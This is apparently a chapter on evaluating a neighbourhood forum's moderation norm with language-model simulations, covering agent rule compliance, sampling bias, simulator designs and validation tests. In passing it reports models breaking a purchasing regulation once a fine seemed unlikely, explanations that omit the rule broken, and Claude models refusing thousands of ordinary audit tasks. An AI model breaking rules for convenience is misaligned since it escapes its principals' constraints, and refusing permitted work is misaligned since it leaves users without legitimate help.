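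In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pool. Every round, they also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions receive extra tokens, which they can spend to reduce other members' payoffs. An agent can escape the norm by choosing the other group, much as forum members can move their gossip to a private chat. If the state covered only the forum, their departure would count as a gain for privacy.

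The remaining way is to instruct the simulated members to mark posts that name a private person, but let them decide whether to comply. The simulator then works out what happens when they don't mark one. This measures how well the norm works as these particular agents follow it. It can be combined with the suspension, and for an actual forum it is the most realistic set-up. The version with perfect compliance is still worth running, because if the norm does little for privacy even when everybody obeys, better enforcement won't help.

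When agents can break the norm, the simulation has to record each violation. Suppose that over 30 days the members write 120 posts naming a private person, and privacy hardly improves. If they marked 110 of the posts, the norm is probably weak, perhaps because the moderator approves nearly everything. If they marked only 30, they mostly broke the norm. The alignment degree could be the same in both cases, though the first calls for a different rule and the second for better enforcement. The simulation should therefore record, for each post, whether the norm applied, whether the author complied and whether the moderator noticed. It should also record needless compliance, because a member who marks a post about a councillor just to be safe delays it without benefiting privacy.

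*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates road users that keep a log of this kind. Each agent rates its situation on several scales, including how legitimate it would be to break the rule, then decides whether to comply and records the decision with a justification. In one scenario, agents cross against a red light to escape a fire and go back to obeying the signals once the danger has passed. But agents are instructed to comply whenever legitimacy falls below a personal threshold, however convenient a violation would be. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how often people break rules for convenience, which is probably the most common reason for skipping a moderation queue.

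### How simulated agents follow rules

Imposing a norm by telling it to the agents is informative only if they obey and disobey it roughly as people would. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that they do, though the agents' errors are not all in the same direction.

Compliance varies widely between models and with small changes of wording. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose among five suppliers of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the certified suppliers were much more expensive and slower than the rest. When the prompt stated that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time,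 but compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4. Each percentage is based on at most 25 trials, so only large differences like these are informative.

People might show a similar drop. Okamoto and colleagues compare it to a well-known study of day-care centres, where introducing a fine for late pick-ups made parents come late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. But no people did the purchasing task, so we don't know how large their drop would have been.

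Across all the wordings and penalties, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. This range probably understates how well the models obey rules, because one wording states that certified suppliers aren't mandatory and another says only that a regulation exists. An agent that picks a cheap supplier in those cases has hardly broken a rule. The lesson for the forum is to use the exact wording that real members would see, and to run the simulation with several models.

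Okamoto and colleagues also classified agents' explanations for 6,743 choices of an uncertified supplier. In 4% of the explanations, the agent never mentioned the regulation. A record of violations should therefore be based on agents' actions rather than their explanations.

In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) compared models directly with people. They wrote 1,200 workplace scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. For example, a warranty excludes damage caused by the customer, but the customer is upset and the company wants to keep their business. Seven people judged each scenario, choosing whether to comply with the rule, make an exception or pass the decision to a superior. Without further pressure, people complied in 71.8% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss were close, at 65% to 71%. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 complied in only 1.6% to 26%, and GPT-4.1-mini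 passed 79.8% of its decisions to a superior.

The leading models stopped resembling people when the scenario offered a personal benefit, such as a bonus, for breaking the rule. People then made an exception 20.1% of the time, about twice as often as before, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in 0.6% to 4% of cases. The people were answering hypothetical questions, so a real bonus might have led them to make even more exceptions. On the forum, someone who names a neighbour often has something to gain, such as winning an argument about parking. Simulated members based on these models may therefore mark their posts more often than real members would, which would make the norm appear to protect privacy better than it does.

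Simulations may err in the opposite direction on sanctions. When people in a public goods game can pay to punish one another, their contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option lowered simulated agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. An estimate of the punishment rule's alignment with cooperation based on these agents would have had the wrong sign. The agents also showed almost no tendency to retaliate after being punished, though people often do. A simulated forum could therefore miss both the deterrent effect of a suspension and the angry posts that follow one.

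Simulated members may be too similar to one another even when their average behavior is right. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models and selected the model whose average cooperation was closest to the human data. On a regular grid of players, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 among people and 0.069 among agents. Giving the agents different personas made little difference.

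The game had no norm to obey, but the same narrowness would distort an estimate for the forum. Suppose members mark 80% of the posts they should. If everyone forgets one time in five, suspending violators eventually removes most of the active members and silences a lot of harmless discussion. If a fifth of the members never mark anything, only they get suspended. The compliance rate is the same in both cases, but the effects on open discussion are very different.

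### The matched run without the norm

Relative alignment needs a second set of paths on which the norm doesn't apply. Okamoto and colleagues also ran their purchasing assistant without the regulation. On the forum, the two sets should share the starting discussions, the number of days, the hidden facts, the members and the model. If an outside event such as a burglary happens on day 3 of one path, it should also happen on day 3 of the paired path. The texts will diverge after the first differing post, so the two paths can't match in every detail.

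The simulation without the norm models the forum as it is now, including its ban on insults and the moderator's habit of deleting the worst posts. It should still record which posts name a private person, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the norm reduced their number or only delayed them.

Reading a rule about naming people may make members think more about naming people, whatever the rule requires. A further run with an irrelevant rule of similar length, such as one about the format of titles, would show how much of the difference comes from reading any rule at all.

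An inaccurate baseline can also hide the norm's effect. Developers train language models to be considerate, so simulated members may avoid naming their neighbours even when no rule requires it. The real forum's archive shows about four posts a day that name neighbours, or 120 in 30 days. If the simulated forum without the norm produces only 30 in that time, even perfect compliance can stop only 30 from appearing unreviewed, and the estimate will greatly understate the norm's usefulness. Researchers can easily check for this before simulating the norm by counting these posts in the archive and in the baseline run.

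## Sampling paths with a language model

Once the modeller has settled the state, the length of a step and the way of imposing the norm, the simulator can produce the paths that the alignment degree averages. The procedure is the same for most simulators:

1. Draw a starting state. For the forum, this is the record of a real day from the archive plus a guess at the hidden facts, such as who belongs to which chat group.
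2. Draw the actions. Each simulated member has read the norm and decides whether to post, what to write and whether to mark it. The moderator decides what to approve.
3. Generate the next state, starting with the direct results of the actions and then adding what follows from them, such as gossip.
4. Check the proposed state against the forum's rules. For example, a marked post can't have readers before the moderator approves it.
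5. Store the state if it passes, along with the log of violations. Otherwise correct it or draw again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the path has *l* transitions.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 until there are *x* paths.
8. Run the baseline without the norm from the same *x* starting states.

The check and the stored record matter because the result of an action may only show much later. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The deletion may print nothing, but trying to read the file many steps later should produce an error. The paper's simulator, Trace2Env, therefore proposes both a visible response and a list of changes to the stored state for each action. A separate program tries out the changes on a copy, tests them against the known rules and saves them only if they pass. Trace2Env also treats a missing entry as unknown rather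 than false. If the forum's record doesn't mention whether Mr Hill has seen a thread about himself, the simulator should leave open whether he has.

Drawing again after a failed check can bias the sample. Suppose a name spreads in 30% of the proposed states, and half of those fail the check because the simulator got the number of readers wrong, while all other states pass. If every failure leads to a fresh draw, the name spreads in only 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the stored states. Correcting the number of readers and keeping the rest of the proposal avoids this bias.

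### Simulator designs

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes models that predict one step from simulators, which chain steps together while respecting the rules of their domain. The ways to build a simulator for the forum differ greatly in cost. The table assumes that each member decides once a day what to do, and that the program in the fourth row uses frequencies in the archive to pick who posts.

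| Design | Model calls for one 30-day path | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes each day | 30 | Members act on facts they couldn't know |
| Separate members and moderator, with a referee | 9,060 | The referee's habits affect every outcome |
| A model trained on recorded days | 30, after training | The records contain no days under the new norm |
| A program for the rules, a model for the posts | 1,200 | A wrong rule is wrong on every path |
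| A model that predicts the distribution of outcomes | 1, after training | Rare outcomes are missing |

With separate members, 100 paths under the norm and 100 without it would take about 1.8 million calls.

A single model that narrates everything is the easiest simulator to set up. But the model has the hidden record in its prompt when it writes a member's post, so the member may respond to a screenshot that only two other people know about. The model may also produce a good story instead of a likely one. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, treat drama and simulation as separate aims that call for different settings. The plot can override consistent procedure in a drama, but a simulation needs a realistic projection from the starting conditions. A narrator without such settings might end a quarrel with an apology,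 though many quarrels on a real forum gradually stop without one.

Concordia, the library with a Game Master, avoids the problem of shared knowledge by giving each simulated person a separate memory and separate observations. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that the Game Master also checks that each change to the variables it tracks is valid. In the 2025 version that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe, the Game Master consists of interchangeable components, some in ordinary code and some relying on a language model, so code can run the forum's queue while a model handles the gossip. Simulated people can act in turn, simultaneously or whenever they like, and the last option suits a forum.

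Recent studies have used the Game Master to keep simulations within a fixed procedure. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreates laboratory experiments in Concordia by dividing them into scenes, each with a set place, cast and list of events. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated government institutions under three systems of rules and tried to keep the Game Master from causing the corruption they were looking for. They had it only react to what the agents did, named no preferred outcome in its prompt, and put the rules in the agents' memories instead of that prompt. Putting the norm in the agents' memories also makes sense for the forum, because a Game Master with the norm in its prompt might hold back unmarked posts, which would make the norm impossible to break. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru still can't rule out that the way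 the Game Master settled contested actions contributed to the differences between the systems. Running part of the simulation with a different Game Master would help to show how much this matters.

Training a simulator on recorded transitions, as Li and colleagues did, replaces the referee's guesses with evidence. But the forum's archive contains no day on which posts waited for approval, so the trained model would have to extrapolate to predict the effects of this new norm. Records from another forum with a moderation queue would help. Trace2Env uses records without training. It turns them into a reference work of rules and examples, which a language model consults at each step. The model also judges whether each example can supply facts or only the form of a response. For instance, an old thread about a babysitter may show how quickly a rumour travels, but the model shouldn't add that babysitter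 to a new path.

### Programs for the rules

When the rules are explicit, a language model can write the simulator as a program instead of predicting each step itself. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a plain-language description of the rules into a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. They accept the function only if it has the right form and runs on test cases without violating conditions that must always hold. A second model can also review it. Accepted programs reproduced all 24 of their 20-step test runs exactly, while a language model predicting step by step completed none. A program can include chance events by taking a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Anyone can then replay a path, and the runs with and without the norm can use the same random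 draws.

A program can pass the checks, which test whether it runs and obeys the stated conditions, and still have the wrong rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues had a small model write the programs, every one passed the checks, though none was correct in every case. A program for the forum might publish all waiting posts at eight in the evening, including those the moderator rejected. It would still satisfy the condition that no marked post appears before the evening review. The mistake would affect every path, so averaging over more paths wouldn't reduce the resulting error.

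A program also can't produce what an angry neighbour would write, so the natural division is for code to handle the clock, the queue, suspensions and reader counts, and for a language model to write the posts. Simulating can also be separated from judging. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested Jev, a model that gives a probability to each option on a list without writing out any reasoning. In simple two-player games where the most tempting move was wrong, Jev chose correctly only 33% of the time. It usually predicted the opponent's move correctly when asked separately, and once the prompt stated that move, it chose correctly 98% of the time. Jev did not use what it could predict when it had to predict and choose in a single call. Models that reason at length may cope better with both tasks at once, but it is still safer to simulate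 what happens under the norm first and then ask in a separate call how good the result is for privacy.

### Predicting the outcomes directly

A model can also predict the distribution of outcomes directly, without sampling a path. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do this for negotiations and other conversations. It takes the conversation so far and a proposed action, and returns several kinds of response. Each comes with a probability, a sample reply and the expected outcomes, immediately and at the end of the conversation. In the paper's example, a buyer accepts a price of $90 with probability 0.6 and a price of $80 with probability 0.9. The expected revenues are $54 and $72, so the seller should ask for $80. If the model predicted only the most likely response, it would predict acceptance at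 both prices, and $90 would look better.

The calculation has the same form as the expected preference:

expected outcome = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> × *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability of response type *k* and *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average outcome when it occurs. If the outcome is the value score of the final state, this sum estimates the final-state alignment degree for one starting state, without sampling any paths.

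To collect training data, Pham and colleagues saved the full state of a simulated conversation and took the same action from it 50 times, with other language models playing the partners. A program grouped the 50 responses by type, such as acceptance or counteroffer, and then by similarity of wording, so different wordings of one outcome were usually counted together. Each group's share of the 50 became its target probability. Pham and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, to reproduce these distributions. Further training rewarded it for matching the frequencies, covering the range of responses and predicting the outcomes.

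They tested the model by letting agents use its predictions to choose actions in five environments. It gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures. In the role-playing environment, it used 16.2 times fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than simulating 30 continuations of each action. In the negotiation environment, customers' average utility was 273, compared with 256 for agents that used the 30 continuations. Giving all the predicted responses equal probability lowered the 273 to 255, and keeping only the likeliest response lowered it to 244. In the role-playing environment, equal probabilities made hardly any difference.

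The method has drawbacks for evaluating norms. A response with a true probability of 1% is absent from a sample of 50 about 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>), and a rare leak may do most of the harm to privacy. The probabilities also describe simulated partners, not real people. The predictions of final outcomes assume that everyone keeps behaving as they did in the training runs. A new norm changes behaviour, so the modeller would have to simulate the forum under that norm to collect suitable training data. This extra simulation is worthwhile for comparing many variants of a norm, but not for evaluating a single one.

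### Why repeated samples mislead

When a language model makes some of the choices, the average over sampled paths approaches the expected value under that model's probabilities, which may differ from what would happen in the world. Sampling more paths reduces the noise in the average but not this difference.

The difference can be large even when the model is given the correct probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to produce one of two answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It gave the more likely answer every time. The earlier example has the same probabilities, with a 0.7 chance that a member takes Mr Hill's name out of a post (+0.4 for privacy) and a 0.3 chance that the member lets it spread (-0.4). The expected preference is 0.16, but a simulator with this fault would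 remove the name on every path and give an estimate of 0.40. Because every path would give the same result, the estimate would also look extremely precise.

Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the model's probabilities before it picks each word, does not always solve the problem. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o favoured its first choice over its second by odds of about a million to one. According to Jang and colleagues, reducing those odds to 70:30 would require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

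GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have shown the same fault. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.5 Flash, to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. An attacker who knew a model's habits would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against truly random inspections. So if the forum's norm included spot checks of unmarked posts, code should choose which posts to check. In another test, reordering the options changed which ones the models favoured. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that more complicated distributions were harder still for the 11 models it tested.

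Part of the cause is that developers turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant by training it to produce the kind of response people prefer in comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to give the more typical response a higher overall rating. In their mathematical account, training on such ratings raises the original probability of each equally good response to a power *γ* greater than 1, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If *γ* is 3, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.93 and 0.07. Preferences can't be the only cause, because Jang and colleagues also found the fault in a Mistral model that was reportedly tuned on example answers alone.

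Longer texts show a similar lack of variety. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models' story completions stayed similar even at high temperatures, and that chat formatting markers reduced the variety further. *PRISM* (2026) describes repeated samples as returning to the same trajectories. On the forum, calls for calm might follow an accusation on path after path. Jang and colleagues warn that simulations of this kind may understate rare behaviour.

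### Getting more realistic variety

The most useful remedy is to let ordinary code make the random choices. GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues requested one answer per call, its error was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), but the error fell to 0.03 when it listed examples or stated probabilities. A simulator can therefore list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, pick one with a random number generator, and then write it out in full. Gu and colleagues instead put a random number in the prompt and had the model convert it into an outcome. Larger models did this reliably for simple distributions, but it takes extra reasoning at every draw. Letting the model write and run its own random-number code was risky, because the system running the code could start from the same seed each time.

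Verbalized sampling also asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, and the prompt that Zhang and colleagues recommend asks for five. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 87% for one version of verbalized sampling and 93% for the simpler request. Coverage only measures the range of answers, though, and calculating an alignment degree also requires their probabilities.

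One version of the prompt restricts the model to responses with a probability below 0.10. This is a good way to look for disasters, such as a false accusation that reaches someone's employer. Averaging those paths as if they were ordinary draws would make the forum seem far more dangerous than it is.

The model's stated probabilities may still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. But people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. They probably write more about feuds than about accusations that everyone ignored. If the archive shows what share of accusations received no reply, the simulator should use that figure instead of the model's estimate.

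Other remedies change the prompt or the model:

- Jang and colleagues varied the order of options, the phrasing of the question and the place in the prompt where they described the simulated person. The error against real survey answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.
- *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first samples a short plan at a high temperature, then writes it out at the normal temperature. On the forum, the plan might be "nobody replies".
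- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a technique that adds random strings to the prompt as a source of chance.
- *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions made them better at it, and that the improvement carried over to ordinary language.

Showing the simulator all its earlier paths and asking for a different one can distort the sample. Gu and colleagues found that samples produced with the earlier ones in view tended to avoid recent values. Here, this could make unusual events more common in the simulated paths than on the real forum, and the paths would no longer be independent.

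### One path on the forum

Suppose the path begins on a day when a member's cat has died and she suspects Mr Hill. The hidden record includes a private chat group that 25 of the forum's members belong to.

On day 1, the simulator lists three things the cat's owner might do: name Mr Hill in a marked post (probability 0.55), leave out his name (0.30), or name him in an unmarked post (0.15). The code draws 0.62, which falls in the range for leaving out the name. The language model then writes a post about "the man at the end of Mill Lane". The norm doesn't apply to this post, so the program publishes it at once.

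On day 2, another member replies with Mr Hill's name and doesn't mark the reply. The log records a violation. The moderator has a 50% chance of noticing, and in this draw doesn't notice. The language model nevertheless proposes a state for that evening in which the moderator has deleted the reply. The check finds the contradiction and removes the deletion, so the reply stays up and 90 members read it.

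On day 3, one of them copies the reply into the chat group. Mr Hill's sister, who is also a member, writes that he has been in hospital all week. Her post names him, so she marks it, and approval takes nine hours. By then 140 members have read the accusation, and nobody passes her answer on to the chat group.

In the paired run without the norm, the owner names Mr Hill with probability 0.90, so the same draw of 0.62 leads her to name him on day 1. His sister's answer appears within minutes of her writing it. The norm kept his name off the forum for a day, but it also delayed his defence. A draw below 0.55 would have sent the original accusation to the queue instead, so this pair of paths isn't enough to tell whether the norm serves privacy. A better rule to simulate next might exempt posts that defend someone whom another member has already named.

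## Testing whether simulated paths are accurate

The path about Mr Hill is believable, but a simulator can produce believable paths that would never occur on the real forum. Researchers test simulators in four main ways. In a next-state test, they give the simulator a real state and a real action, and compare its prediction with what happened. In a consistency test, they check a whole simulated path for contradictions, such as a deleted post that keeps gaining readers. In a replay test, they carry out the actions chosen inside the simulator in the real environment and check whether the results match. In an effect test, they compare a norm's effect in the simulation with its effect in reality.

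### Why the norm's effect matters most

Relative alignment is the difference between two degrees, and the simulator makes an error in each. Let *A*<sub>1</sub> be the true degree with the norm, *A*<sub>0</sub> the true degree without it, and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub> the two errors. Then

simulated relative alignment = (*A*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>) - (*A*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sub>0</sub>) = (*A*<sub>1</sub> - *A*<sub>0</sub>) + (*e*<sub>1</sub> - *e*<sub>0</sub>)

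Errors in the two degrees cancel in the relative alignment if they have the same size and sign. Suppose the forum's true degrees for privacy are 0.45 with the moderation norm and 0.30 without it, so the relative alignment is 0.15. A simulator with overly considerate members might give 0.65 and 0.50. Both degrees are too high by 0.20, but their difference is still 0.15. Another simulator might give 0.40 and 0.35. Each degree is off by only 0.05, but the errors have opposite signs, so the difference shrinks to 0.05. The second simulator would probably do better in a next-state test, but the first is better for deciding about the norm.

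Only the effect test therefore gives direct evidence about relative alignment. It can't be skipped on the assumption that errors cancel, because a single fault can distort the two sets of paths differently. If the simulated members are so considerate that they hardly ever name a neighbour, the norm has little to prevent, and its simulated effect will be too small. Errors are more likely to cancel when the fault is in something the norm doesn't affect, such as the number of posts about lost cats.

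The other tests are still worth running. An effect test is possible only for the few norms whose real effects someone has measured, whereas a next-state test requires only records. The other tests also help find the cause when a simulated effect is wrong.

### Predicting the next state

Text games are convenient for next-state tests because the game program stores the exact state. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on transitions from 31 games, and it correctly predicted at most 59.9% of those in which the state changed. It did better on the direct results of actions (up to 77.1%) than on changes the environment then made by itself (up to 49.7%). Four of the researchers also tried the task and averaged 80%, against about 50% for GPT-4. But this comparison used the five games on which GPT-4 scored lowest, so it exaggerates the gap.

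Accuracy on transitions that change something is more informative than overall accuracy. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same games by rewarding correct predictions. Its overall accuracy reached 63.2%, close to the 64.8% they list for GPT-4. On transitions that changed something, it scored 33.8%, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. The small model had mostly become better at recognizing when nothing happens. Most of a forum's record stays the same from one day to the next. If a tenth of the fields change daily, a simulator that copies yesterday's record gets 90% of them right, but it will show no effect for any norm tested in it.

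The October 2026 benchmark by Saban and colleagues tests newer models on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly half of the 1,632 tasks, and the runner-up, Grok 4.6, solved 28%. Success depended heavily on how far an action's effects spread. The 20 models averaged 43% when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5% when it also changed things it did not name, though GPT-6 Astra scored 34% on this last kind. Most of the effects that matter for privacy on the forum are also of this last kind. For example, approving a post changes who has read it, who is angry and who copies it elsewhere.

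The 5% probably understates how well models would predict gossip. Nearly all the tasks behind it are long audits of records, where one wrong value makes the whole answer a failure. Saban and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, and four Claude models refused thousands of requests, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks.

In one game, earlier turns had used up a limit on crafting items, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that another attempt would succeed. That prediction would have been sensible based on the last action alone. In one of the audits, Grok 4.6 started from 262 instead of the hidden value, 89, then applied all the rules correctly to the wrong number. A similar error on the forum would be simulating a post on day 9 by a member who is still suspended, because the model failed to account for the suspension on day 4. Code that stores and checks suspensions prevents this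 error with any model.

### Training on the environment's own records

Training a simulator on records of the environment can help more than using a larger model. Li and colleagues collected records in five text environments, mostly by letting GPT-4o act in them, and trained two small open models on them. They compared these with larger models that were only prompted, using instructions and either three examples or none. The table gives the best result from any of the larger models and the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the trained models. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real next state exactly.

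| Environment | Content | Best prompted model | Trained model | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | School science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

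The trained model was almost perfect in two of the environments with a bounded set of states, but predicted only 49% of the responses to open-ended tool calls exactly. Part of the shortfall comes from differences in wording, as the model scored 79% on a measure of word overlap with the real responses. The TextWorld figures are also too low, because several descriptions can fit the same state. Different wording doesn't affect an alignment degree if the value score stays the same, so an evaluator of the forum simulator should compare the fields that privacy and open discussion depend on rather than the full text.

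Such training needs a lot of data. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded paths in the three bounded environments, but kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop. Accuracy on the tool calls was still improving at 160,000 examples. The forum's archive grows by 365 daily transitions a year, so anyone training a simulator on it would have to pool the archives of many forums or predict single posts instead of days.

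### Replaying simulated actions

The last column of the table comes from the replay test. An agent attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, then attempts them again in the simulator. The researchers then repeat the agent's simulator actions in the real environment. The replay ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the seven agents that Li and colleagues tested completed 61.5% of the tasks directly and 59.2% on replay, a ratio of 0.96. In WebShop, the rates were 30.2% and 20.1%, a ratio of 0.67.

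WebShop is harder mainly because the simulator has to make up search results, and an agent may choose a product that the real shop doesn't list. When Li and colleagues started the simulated paths with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to almost 1. This strongly supports putting real material into a simulation wherever possible, but only material that the norm can't affect is safe to use throughout a path. A simulation of the forum can include the real burglary on day 3 and the council's real decision on day 10, but not the real replies from day 10, because members wrote them under the old rules.

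The ratio also depends on which agent is acting. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, it was only 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute such results to agents taking actions that seldom appear in the training records, which came from GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, they replaced the GPT-4o records with the same number of records from four different agents, and the ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81. A new norm creates the same problem, since its purpose is to make members act in ways that the archive doesn't contain.

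A high ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares two success rates rather than individual paths. If the replayed actions failed on half of the tasks the agent completes directly but succeeded on as many others, the ratio would still be 1. It can also exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld (1.07).

Very low ratios are easier to interpret, such as one that Long and colleagues reported in October 2026. Their agent completed 93% of 100 household tasks in the real ALFWorld and 97% in a simulator that worked from a prompt alone. When they replayed the simulated actions in the real ALFWorld, 3% of the tasks succeeded. With Trace2Env, a simulator that consults recorded transitions and checks each proposed change, the agent completed 88% in simulation and 85% on replay. The two simulators differed less in SciWorld, where success fell from 92.5% to 45% with the prompted simulator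 and from 87.5% to 60% with Trace2Env.

One of their examples shows how a success rate can collapse like this. The agent typed a command beginning with "put", a form ALFWorld doesn't support; the valid verb is "move". The prompted simulator reported that the object was in its new place. The rest of the path followed logically from that false report, so it contained no contradiction and would have passed a consistency test. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent went on to find the right command. A forum simulator that made the same kind of error would show every marked post reaching the queue and every suspension taking effect, which would make almost any norm look better than it is.

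An evaluator can replay a simulated month only on the forum's software, by installing a copy, submitting the simulated posts and checking that the queue holds the same ones as in the simulation. The replay can't include the 300 neighbours who use the real forum, because they won't write posts to match the simulation.

### Ranking the options

A simulator used to choose between actions or between norms has to rank them correctly, so an error that raises all the predicted outcomes equally does no harm. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes an experiment that measures how useful a simulator is for choosing actions, separately from how accurate it is. An agent proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the outcome of each, and the agent's own language model rates the predictions from 1 to 10. The agent then takes the highest-rated action. Comparing the reward it collects with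 what it would collect using a perfect simulator shows how useful the simulator is.

In September 2026, Schwoebel and colleagues reported such a test with a simulated software team that has to deliver features without piling up bugs and badly written code. A planner that looked three steps ahead using a verified program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. A simple rule of thumb with no lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that looked two steps ahead with a language model as the simulator scored 0.0, worse than both the rule of thumb and random actions.

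We can't infer from this result that the leading language models would plan this badly. The model tested was small enough to run on a laptop, and its planner looked ahead one step less to save computation. Also, when the model's reply was not in a readable format, the software treated the step as one in which nothing changed, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how often that happened. But the result does show that a simulator can be worse than no simulator, so a forum that picks its rules by simulation could end up worse off than one that relies on the moderator's judgement.

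An effect test is easy to run when the rules are available as a program. The tax society of Montes and Sierra would be suitable, since the best taxes raise its equality score by 0.61. An evaluator could describe the society in words to a language-model simulator, run it with and without the taxes, and compare the simulated effect with the true one. The evaluator could also change the tax rates first and recompute the true effect, in case the model's training text included the published one. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a related check on classic rule-based models of society. Its language-model agents receive the same observations and choose from the same actions as the agents in the original models, and the check compares both the group's final outcome and the events leading to it. Failing such tests would be a good reason not to use a simulator for the forum, but passing them isn't enough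 to qualify it, because people's decisions matter more there than arithmetic.

### Do models predict how people respond?

For people, a randomized experiment is the closest thing to an effect test. Researchers give a message to one group but not another, and the difference between the groups' responses is the treatment effect. They can then ask a language model to predict that effect or to play the participants. People often cite a high correlation between predicted and real effects as a reason to trust simulations. In an archive of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the real effects.

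In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed this archive and compared GPT-4 with a baseline that predicts no effect for every message. They counted a prediction as a match if it was statistically equivalent to the real effect within 0.20 standard deviations (SD). GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects and the baseline matched 72. Many of the real effects were small. The baseline also matched 42 of the 58 effects that GPT-4 matched.

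The other 16 matches are real evidence in GPT-4's favour, since a model with the same amount of noise but no sensitivity to the messages would produce only 1.6 on average. GPT-4 also ranked the effects well, but it got their size wrong. Its raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than guessing zero, compared with 66% less after Shao and colleagues rescaled them using a scale chosen from the other experiments. These two figures imply that the raw predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A simulator like this would be safer to use for ranking norms than for estimating how much any of them achieves.

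Simulations can also show effects that studies of people do not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulated participants, notes that models gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Researchers can easily simulate many participants, and a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant, which may explain part of this figure.

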